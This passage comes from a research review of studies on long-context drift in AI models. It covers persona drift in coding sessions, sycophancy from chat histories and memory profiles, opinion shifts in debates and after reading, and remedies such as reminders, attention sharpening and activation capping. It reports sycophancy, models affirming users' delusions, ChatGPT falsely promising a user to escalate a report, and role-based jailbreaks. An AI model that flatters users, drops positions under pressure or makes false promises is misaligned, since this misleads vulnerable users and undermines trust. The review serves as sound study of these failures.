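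This seems to contradict the finding that coding conversations keep models near the assistant end. Session length cannot explain the conflict, since the drift appeared within 25 steps. More likely, the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal and scored the wording of the answer. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis, its answers did not become hedged again. A model can apparently be near the assistant end and still talk like a colleague with opinions.

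### What the filler did

The drift gap compares two contexts of the same length, so it measures the effect of content and cannot show an effect of length. Detecting a length effect requires a comparison with a context that has no added text.

Ding and colleagues report such a comparison for the larger collection. Scores after real sessions were 0.200 points lower than after filler and 0.684 points lower than with no earlier context. By subtraction, filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the additional effect of the real text. The drift gap measures only that additional effect, so it leaves out most of the total change in this comparison.

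It is too early to attribute the 0.48 points to length. The filler was thousands of words of mock Latin arranged as a conversation, and a model might drop its usual disclaimers because such a strange exchange no longer looks like a normal request for help. The filler also added turns, not just tokens. Repeating the comparison with ordinary prose of several lengths would help separate the effect of length from that of strangeness.

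Still, this is the main evidence suggesting that the persona drifts with length, and it comes from a study that readers could easily cite for the opposite conclusion.

### How much the scores mean

The average effect is also small, with a drift gap of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, and it depends on the judge. When five language models scored the answers, their averages ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so by some judges' scores, real sessions made models slightly more assistant-like than filler did. The large gaps in individual models are more trustworthy. For Haiku 4.5, a test with 250 answers gave a gap of 0.90 points with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. Small samples were misleading, though. With one answer per question, DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of −1.00 at a late checkpoint, but a larger repeat at the same checkpoint gave +0.44.

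The researchers also checked whether their own wording caused the drift. They normally introduced each question by asking the model to set the coding task aside, which might invite a more personal answer. Without that introduction, Sonnet 4.5 still scored 1.18 points lower after the real session than after filler.

Newer models differ from one another as much as older ones do. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested three more models on part of the collection. The gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra gave much the same kind of answers after a real session as after filler, so reading these contexts does not inevitably change a model's persona.

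The scores measure manner and expressed preference, so even a large gap would not show that a model's judgment had weakened. In six models that drifted, the gap was only 0.09 points for questions about plain identity, such as "What is your name?", compared with 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. The models still identified themselves correctly, but they spoke more freely. Choosing Python after a day of working in it may even be a sensible answer. Ding and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models by safety.

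The change in manner can cause practical problems. When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer almost 14 times as long after the real session as after filler. The session did not affect length when the request specified the exact output, such as a yes or no. A short reminder of the model's role, with an example of the right format, restored the usual manner.

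## Do models agree more and change their opinions as context builds up?

A model that talks more freely late in a session may still give sound answers. Telling a user that he behaved well when he did not, or giving up a position without a reason, is a more serious failure. Many studies of these failures compare a long context only with a short one, but Jain and colleagues also included filler of the same length as the long context.

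### Advice after two weeks of chat

After the 38 students in that study had chatted with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, the researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. In all ten, the readers had decided against the person asking. In one, a traveller with a European visa goes to a free hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves a friend in a noisy airport. Each dilemma ends with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the asker had done something wrong.

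Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context:

- synthetic chats, matched in length to a student's own chat
- the student's own chat
- a memory profile of that chat, at most 20 sentences long

The table gives the rate with no context and the rise, in percentage points, with each of the others.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
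| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No rise reported | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | Not significant |

If the synthetic chats count as filler, the length effect is 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The content effect, the further change with a student's own chats, is −1, 3 and 10 points respectively. On this reading, most of the effect of a long personal conversation on these three models came from text unrelated to the person.

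But the assistant in the synthetic chats also complies readily, and a model may continue that pattern when the next user wants reassurance. Testing unrelated prose of the same length would have helped separate the two explanations. The students' chats also varied greatly in length, so the researchers could have checked whether longer ones raised sycophancy more, but their regression has no term for length.

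Llama's 15-point result is the least reliable, because it excludes the many synthetic contexts that made the model produce nonsense. The remaining contexts may also have impaired it in less visible ways, and a muddled reply that misses the fault in the story gets the same score as a flattering one.

All these effect sizes are less certain than they look. The regression allowed the effect of context to vary with gender and politics, so each published figure is the estimate for the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. Differences between the groups were not significant, so the averages over all 38 students may well be similar to the published figures.

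The forum's verdicts are also open to dispute, since the researchers shortened the posts and the asker sometimes seems reasonable. In one post, he only wants a friend's guests gone when he gets home from work. This makes the starting rates hard to interpret but matters less for the changes, because a student's questions about data analysis have no bearing on who was at fault. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with the students' chats or profiles, so a model can evidently read 34,000 tokens of personal context without becoming more flattering.

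### Why a short profile can do more than a long chat

Profiles raised sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4 much more than whole chats did, and the amount of text can't explain the difference. Knowledge of the user doesn't clearly explain it either, since Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini were not significantly more agreeable with the students whose personalities they had inferred more accurately. The instruction to personalize that came with each profile may explain much of the difference.

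A second study fits this suspicion. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models an invented description of the user, 100 to 150 words long, with no instruction about how to use it. On dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, the description made replies warmer and more tentative but did not change how much they blamed the user. A judge comparing replies written with and without the description found that the one with it held the user more responsible 50.3 percent of the time, or about half. However, the models and the measure differed from those of Jain and colleagues, so the missing instruction is only one possible reason for the different result.

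Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) varied the text and the prompt separately in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated short chats in which a user expresses a scientific misconception or a dubious moral rule, then asked a question on which that belief leads to the wrong answer. The model saw either the chat or snippets that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's in 1.6 percent of cases with the chat and 40.2 percent with snippets from Mem0, one of the memory systems. All five models tested became more sycophantic on these questions with each of three memory systems.

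The effects on science questions were smaller, and the published figures for them are inconsistent. For GPT-5.2, the share of right answers that changed to the user's option is higher than the share that changed at all, which is impossible under the study's definitions. The figures for moral questions do not have this problem. The next table shows how often answers to the moral questions moved to the user's view with each combination of text and prompt.

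| Text | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted snippets | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Switching from the minimal prompt to the other one raised the rate by 9 points with the chat and by 4 with the snippets. Replacing the chat with snippets raised it by 15 points under the minimal prompt and by 10 under the other. The content of the profile therefore affected the rate more than the wording around it did.

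The problem with snippets seems to be that they leave out the assistant's objections. Mem0 keeps mainly what the user said, so it may keep a note that the user thinks a knee bends at most 115 degrees but omit the assistant's objection. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the chat, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

Bensal and colleagues also replaced Mem0's snippets with summaries that were about equally short but covered both speakers. GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions was 41.0 percent with the snippets and 12.8 percent with the summaries, so content had a large effect even at similar lengths. The experiment shows that a model can lose a great deal of independence with very little text in its context. It cannot show what happens at 100,000 tokens, because all the texts were short and the moral chats averaged only about 300 words.

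### Political views and the model's role

Models can also please users by presenting issues from the users' point of view, which Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated from 1 to 4 how well each explanation matched their views, without being told which one drew on their chat.

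Adding the chat did not by itself change ratings significantly (+0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini). Ratings rose only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. When the student called the inference "very accurate", they rose by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A chat that revealed no politics was also long but produced no mirroring, which fits an explanation based on content better than one based on length.

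Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information about the user strengthens a model's independence when it acts as an adviser and weakens it when it acts as a peer. When users asked for personal advice, a description of the user made models more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. The personalized reply was more accepting than the unpersonalized one in only 26.8 percent of comparisons. In a debate, where the model had taken a side and the user agreed or disagreed, the personalized reply was the more "open" one 70.4 percent of the time.

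The results differ partly because hedging was classified differently in the two settings. The judge in the debates treated hedging, questions and a lack of confidence as openness, which counted as lost independence. In the advice task, personalized replies also hedged more, in 70.0 percent of comparisons, but the researchers counted this as a polite tone.

The debate experiment did include a filler control for Qwen3-235B, which replaced the description of the user with 136 words about Washington, D.C. The model was no more open with this filler than with no added text. With the filler, the figures were 46.4 percent when the user agreed and 50.0 percent when the user disagreed, compared with 78.5 and 84.5 percent with a description of the user. This rules out the explanation that any added text makes the model yield, but only for one model and a very short text.

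### Opinions that change in debate

Geng and colleagues reported the most striking changes of opinion. In their ten-round debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 44.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B each changed about a quarter.

The researchers asked the question before and after the debate. They describe no control condition in which a model answered twice without a debate, or read ten rounds of conversation about something else in between. Such controls matter more than usual here because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. If a model's answer to a question varies between runs, this selection tends to favor runs in which it gave its less usual answer, and asking again would reverse some of those answers without any debate.

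But random variation is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 54.7 percent. Two independent answers to a two-option question differ more than half the time only if the model usually prefers one option the first time and the other the second. Something in the debate must have changed GPT-5's answers, and the next question is whether it was a good argument.

In a related experiment, one model tried to persuade the other by a single method over ten rounds. GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its positions when the persuader relied on facts and research, and 64.4 percent when it relied on the support of admired or high-status people. Endorsements worked nearly as well as evidence, though they are usually a much weaker reason to change a position, especially on a moral question. This suggests GPT-5 was often yielding to persistence or to the form of the exchange. The difference was larger for Claude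 Sonnet 4, which changed 27.2 percent of its positions after facts and 15.1 percent after endorsements.

The models' stated positions changed early in these conversations and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing in later rounds. Each round added both a new argument and more text, so either could have caused the later changes in behaviour.

### Opinions that change after reading

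Reading is a better test of length because nobody is arguing with the model. Geng and colleagues asked six models to read and summarize long political works, half conservative and half progressive. Before and after this task, the models chose between supporting and opposing statements on issues such as gun control and rent control. In a separate condition, the models researched the same works online and collected mostly short excerpts and summaries.

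| Model | Positions changed after reading | Positions changed after research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Again, no models were given an irrelevant book or simply asked the questions a second time. A model that picks its preferred side 84 percent of the time will contradict itself on about 27 percent of repeated questions (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), so Grok's figure could in principle be pure noise. The research condition helps to estimate the noise, because models in that condition also answered the same questions twice. If ordinary variation was equally common in both conditions, it accounts for at most 10.8 of Grok's 27.2 points, and reading accounts for at least 16. Under the same assumption, reading explains very little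 of the change for Gemini and the two open models at the bottom of the table.

The changes after reading also tended to follow the book's politics, a pattern that neither noise nor length would produce. A hundred thousand tokens of filler might make a model's answers less stable, but it's hard to see why it would make them more conservative.

To study length directly, the researchers had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of a work. With two conservative works, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and *The Conservative Mind*, the models generally changed more as they read more. With two progressive works, any change came early, and further reading added little. The models started out mostly progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. Longer readings also contained more political content, so even the steady increase with the conservative works does not isolate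 the effect of length.

In the masking experiment, the researchers tested which sentences in a work shifted the model's opinions. For each of ten issues, they found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest in meaning to the issue, then either blanked out those sentences or removed everything else. The table shows the results for Grok 4 with three conservative works, which shifted its opinions far more than the average work did.

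| Number of sentences | Positions changed when these were blanked out | Positions changed when only these remained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Grok changed 90.0 percent of its positions when given the complete text. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broad framing of the whole text caused the shifts, because blanking out the relevant sentences made no consistent difference and those sentences alone had less effect. These figures fit the first reason but not the second, since fifty sentences, perhaps a thousand words, changed Grok's positions as much as the full text did, and ten sentences changed them nearly as much. The percentages appear to rest on 30 answers each, so the gap between 76.7 and 90.0 percent is only four answers.

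The sentences on an issue were enough to change Grok's position, but its position could also change without them, and a long context wasn't necessary either. The simplest explanation is that Grok picked up the author's outlook from whatever part of the book it saw and answered accordingly. Asking for a summary that captured the spirit of the work may have encouraged this, since the model had to restate the author's view in its own words.

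This bears on whether the changes were warranted. A reader may fairly change his mind about rent control after reading a good argument about it. If he changes it just as readily when the passages on rent control have been removed, the argument was not the reason. But at 20 words a sentence, 200 sentences are only about 5 percent of an 80,000-word book, so some relevant reasoning surely remained.

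### Pushback, turn after turn

Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of Qwen3-235B argue for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other attacking it. The odds that the defender had reversed its position rose by about 65 percent with each round. Giving the defender a description of its opponent made no significant difference. Reversals became more common when the opponent filled its rebuttals with invented personal experience, even though the limit of 150 to 200 words stayed the same. Personal stories are relevant to some debates, but they are rarely a good reason to abandon a position that evidence did not change.

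The exchange was only about 4,000 words long, far shorter than the average student's chat. Each round was a new attack, so one would expect the rise over ten rounds from accumulating pressure. The defender was also allowed to reconsider if the arguments were compelling, so some of its reversals may have been reasonable.

Models are also more sycophantic on medical questions when the conversation runs over several turns. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99 percent of replies in multi-turn conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.53 percent in single-turn ones. These are rates per reply, so the difference isn't just the result of more chances to fail. The difference between models was far larger, with multi-turn rates ranging from 0.41 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

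Newer tests use longer, more flexible conversations. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to how a determined user behaves, but it makes the effect of length harder to isolate, because a failure at turn 20 may come from a better-targeted challenge rather than the longer context. *FIGS* (2026) points out that some earlier tests counted any changed answer as sycophancy, even a justified one. It scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, so models aren't penalized for empathy.

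### Delusional conversations

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines the ChatGPT transcripts of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Brooks let Steven Adler study the transcripts, which total more than a million words. ChatGPT reinforced Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he finally asked it to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review.

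The case is poor evidence about context length, though it's often the first one people think of when they worry about long conversations. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, more than the leading models accept even now, so ChatGPT can't have had the whole exchange in its context at once.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from a fictional user, isolated and short of sleep, who slides from odd experiences into psychotic beliefs, some of them about the AI. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem, which the researchers call clinical framing. The table gives some of the results.

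| Model | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing from | First advice to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | Day 21 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |

Nine of the 15 models reached a stable clinical framing, and the day counts imply that all nine kept it until their last reply. If a growing context wore down a model's judgment, some models should have recognized the problem and later stopped recognizing it. Claude Opus 3 did waver between clinical and naive replies, and both it and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognized the problem.

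This doesn't show that length is harmless. The messages became more alarming every day, which could have hidden a modest loss of judgment, and each model had only one conversation. An earlier response also isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature because the user had reported only mild symptoms on day 3.

The results of the 30-day test look very different from those of Moore and colleagues, whose models did worse when they saw more of a real delusional conversation. One difference is that GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier replies in the real conversations, and it had often gone along with the user. In the 30-day test, each model read its own replies, so a model that objected on day 5 still had those objections in its context on day 25. If models tend to continue as they began, a longer history should make a cautious model steadier and a compliant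 one worse.

Some evidence supports a split of this kind. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a simulated user who believed that reality is a computer simulation. They compared the models' replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had higher risk and lower safety scores than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All five had the same amount of conversation, so that can't account for the difference between them.

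Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran small experiments, mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5, to find out why models affirm delusional claims in conversation. The models correctly criticized delusional claims that they saw on their own, including ones they had affirmed in conversation, so they had not lacked the knowledge. When told mid-conversation to be honest, a model objected clearly, but it was affirming the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to the old theme.

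That sequence is hard to explain by length alone, because the context was longer after the reminder than before it, yet the model did better for a while. Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier affirmations make it relapse, but did not test this. One test would be to present the same claims to a model after an equally long conversation about gardening, and again after the delusional conversation with the model's affirming replies rewritten as objections.

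## What restores stable behaviour, and what does that reveal about the cause?

The change that restores stable behaviour can help identify what caused the failure. If a model fails at 100,000 tokens but succeeds when someone adds one sentence, length did not make the failure inevitable, because the context is now slightly longer. If the model succeeds only after most of the text is removed, either the length or the content of the deleted text could have caused the failure.

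The weakness of this test is that a remedy can work without acting on the original cause. A pay rise may keep an employee whose real complaint is his manager. Likewise, a reminder that makes a model more obedient everywhere will help in a long conversation, whatever went wrong there. A researcher can check for this by trying the remedy in short contexts too. If *r* is the success rate, then

specific gain = [*r*(long, remedy) − *r*(long)] − [*r*(short, remedy) − *r*(short)]

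A specific gain near zero means the remedy helps everywhere, so it reveals little about why long contexts are harder. Few studies report all four numbers.

### Giving the model less to read

Du and colleagues found that long inputs impair reasoning even when a model can copy out the evidence. As a remedy, they asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then put the recitation and the question into a new prompt without the rest of the input. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o's largest gain on two sets of questions about documents was 4 points.

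Chen and colleagues took a similar approach with safety classifiers, which miss harmful passages in long texts. Their method cuts a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately, and flags the whole text if the classifier judges any piece unsafe. Scores rose by 22 points on average across six classifiers and five tests. Two of those tests contained only harmful texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent on them. The other three used F1, which also penalizes false alarms. The last row of the table gives F1 on the main test.

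| Remedy | Gain at shortest length | Gain at longest length | Specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation, Mistral, mathematics | 5.6 | 31.2 | 25.6 |
| Recitation, GPT-4o, first question set | 1.8 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Recitation, GPT-4o, second question set | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Checking in pieces, six classifiers | 2.3 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

For Mistral and the classifiers, the remedy clearly acts on something specific to long inputs. What that is remains unclear, because both methods shorten the input and also raise the share of relevant text. Du and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause by having the model recite the evidence and then answer with the long input still in context.

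For GPT-4o, recitation helped about as much at 4,000 tokens as at 128,000. On the second question set, its score fell by 8.0 points between those lengths without recitation and by 7.8 points with it. The model may have failed to choose the right passage to recite, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate retrieval.

### Repeating an instruction

Repeating an instruction is a better test because it adds text without removing any. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews two experiments in which a reminder at the end of a prompt restored compliance. The original papers show that one experiment is better evidence than the other.

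The stronger study is *MMMT-IF*, by Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024). They tested three models in 71 chats about images, each up to 20 turns long. In each chat, the user gave up to six instructions that applied to every later answer, such as starting each sentence with the letter S, and a program checked whether the models complied. The researchers then repeated the test with a list of all the instructions at the end of the context, leaving the originals in place.

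| Model | Instructions followed | With the list at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

Claude with the list did slightly better than the people who wrote reference answers for the same chats, who followed 94 percent of the instructions. The accumulated conversation had evidently not left it unable to comply. But the list moves the instructions closer to the reply, doubles their share of the text and gathers them in one place, and any of these could explain the gain. The list might also have helped as early as turn two, but the published averages do not show whether it did. The models were still not dependable with the list, since the share of turns on which all four attempts followed every instruction rose from 16 percent to only 43 percent.

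In the second experiment, from *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) combined formatting rules with extra tasks such as arithmetic or summarizing a news article. Compliance was 86 to 89 percent with no extra task and 67 to 88 percent with one. It rose to 90 to 100 percent when the prompt labelled the rule as important and ended with a reminder to follow the earlier formatting instructions.

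Kutomanov describes this as repeating the instruction, but the closing sentence only referred back to it. The reminder version also left out the original writing request, so the model had one task instead of two. That may be why its score was often higher than the score with no extra task. Mittal varied workload more than length, so the result is weak evidence about long contexts.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders given during a conversation. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. Every four messages, the same models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a maximum score of 54. The table shows how the average score changed and how much each kind of reminder slowed its decline after reminders began.

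| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona description | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| An instruction naming the behaviour to correct | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover reminders given on a fixed schedule and reminders given only when the score had drifted. Waiting for drift worked no better overall than the fixed schedule.

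*Prompting Against Persona Drift* repeated the full description just before a reply, but scores stayed well below where they began. The test understates the recovery, because each reminder applied to one reply while each rating covered two. Even so, full recovery in the reminded reply would have brought the last score to about 17, and it was 13. If dilution or distance were the whole problem, the reminder should have restored that reply completely. Something else probably held the behaviour down, perhaps the student's own earlier replies, which had become steadily less symptomatic.

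The instruction naming specific behaviour did much better, which suggests that a reminder's content matters more than its presence. But the model that wrote these instructions saw the ratings on all 18 symptoms, so it could tailor them to the score.

### Changing the model and leaving the text alone

Some remedies change the model's calculations but leave the context alone. Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt drops as chatbots drift from it, and designed split-softmax, which raises this attention as the model writes and needs no retraining. They report that it balanced obedience and general performance better than repeating the system prompt before each user message. It also did better than a method that runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference.

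This is good evidence that attention affects compliance at a fixed length, but weaker evidence that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention would presumably make an instruction more influential in the first turn too.

Chen and colleagues sharpened attention only in the few heads of their classifiers that consistently picked out harmful passages. They divided those heads' scores by a number τ below 1 before applying softmax, which multiplies every lead by 1/τ. In the earlier dilution example, a 50-token instruction with a 3-point lead got 1 percent of the attention among 100,000 other tokens. Setting τ to 0.5 raises the lead to 6 and the share to about 17 percent, and setting it to 0.3 raises the lead to 10 and the share to about 92 percent.

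On the same five tests, sharpening raised scores by 13 points on average, a little over half the gain from checking in pieces. The gain from sharpening ranged from 1 point for a classifier that was already good to 28 for a poor one. Because the classifier still reads the whole text, this improvement supports dilution as a cause more directly than the gain from checking in pieces does.

Activation capping applies the same idea to persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, who had traced drift along the Assistant Axis, set a floor τ under a model's position on that axis (a different τ from the one above). If *h* is the activation at some layer, *p* its position and *u* the axis scaled to length 1, the method replaces *h* with

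*h*′ = *h* + max(τ − *p*, 0) · *u*

If the position falls below the floor, the method adds just enough to bring it up to the floor, and otherwise it changes nothing. In the earlier two-number example, where only the first number affects position, a floor of 3 turns (1.5, 9) into (3, 9).

Capping prevented the harmful replies in the long conversations described earlier, even though every message remained in the context. It also roughly halved harmful answers when users tried to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a harmful role, and scores on standard ability tests changed little. Those attacks can be short, so capping does not act on something found only in long contexts. It requires access to a model's internals, and it could also interfere when a novelist wants the model to speak as a ghost.

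Capping may not correct every kind of drift. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the same axis, its answers did not become hedged again. But they added a fixed push at one layer instead of enforcing a minimum, as capping does, so capping might have worked better.

Further training can also make a model safer without shortening the context. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with long inputs, and Ackerman and Panickssery showed it in 2025 with long runs of bad examples. But Huang and colleagues got most of their gain without training on long inputs, so much of the original failure may have come from weak safety training in general. Most newer assistants stayed safe when Fu and colleagues buried harmful requests in novels, but developers have not published enough about their training to show whether long safety examples are the reason.

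### A reminder and its placebo

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the assistant's manner with a message of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It describes the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, and includes an example answer consisting of only a single command. They inserted the anchor after real coding sessions and asked Claude Sonnet 5 the usual personal questions. For comparison, they used placebos, which were exchanges with the same structure about unrelated topics such as converting kilometres to metres.

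| Text added to the session | Average score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The model gave an assistant-like answer with the session still in its context, so the session's length did not prevent one. The effect was still strong about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded toward the score measured with nothing added.

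Whether the anchor undid the drift is less clear. A model gets the top score by disclaiming personal preferences, and the anchor states that the model has none, which nearly dictates the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, which stated preferences freely even after filler, scored 2.77 with the anchor, so the message had given it a way of answering that it did not have before.

In a variant that better tests the effect of distance, the researchers put the identity reminder in the system prompt, before the test context of about 30,000 characters. Four Claude models then scored between 2.50 and 2.85, compared with 2.77 to 3.00 when the reminder came just before the question. An instruction at the far end of the context kept most of its effect, at least over this length, which is now modest.

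The anchor's message about identity made no detectable difference on practical tasks. Ding and colleagues asked for output in four exact formats, such as a table with fixed columns or a list of words in reverse order, and used a program to check 1,440 outputs. The model got the format right 82.1 percent of the time with nothing added, 90.2 percent with the anchor and 89.4 percent with the unit-conversion placebo. The 95 percent interval for the difference between anchor and placebo ran from −3.8 to 5.6 points. When nothing was added, nearly all the failures were correct answers wrapped in unwanted formatting marks.

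A few terse exchanges were therefore enough to make the model terse, whatever their topic. This fits the idea that a model imitates the style of the text before it and that recent examples strongly influence it. But every condition included a coding session, so the test does not show how many of the formatting failures the session caused. The placebo might improve formatting just as much in a new chat.

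### What compaction leaves behind

Compaction seems to be the most direct test because it shortens the context, which should reduce persona drift if length caused it. Ding and colleagues compared the drift gap before and after 169 compactions in real sessions and found an average change of −0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.019. They conclude that compaction neither resets drift nor makes it worse.

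The figures rule out a complete reset, since the average gap was 0.165 points, but a partial reset remains possible because a fall of 0.074 would remove almost half of that gap. The timing of the tests may also have hidden a temporary improvement. In the main session, the researchers tested the model 100 steps after each compaction, and some models had drifted within 25 steps of starting.

More basically, the drift gap cannot show an effect of length, before or after compaction. The researchers also cut most test contexts to a fixed size, so the context after a compaction was not necessarily shorter than the one before. A smaller run with uncut contexts found almost no change in the gap from the start of a session to its end (0.01 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.18), but it used the same kind of comparison, so it cannot show an effect of length either.

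So the result is good evidence about the effect of content. Whatever distinguishes a real working session from mock Latin mostly survives compaction or returns soon afterwards, as one would expect if the summary and the next few steps still look like a working session. To test for an effect of length, researchers would need the model's plain scores immediately before and after compaction, with the whole context left in, and its score in a new chat.
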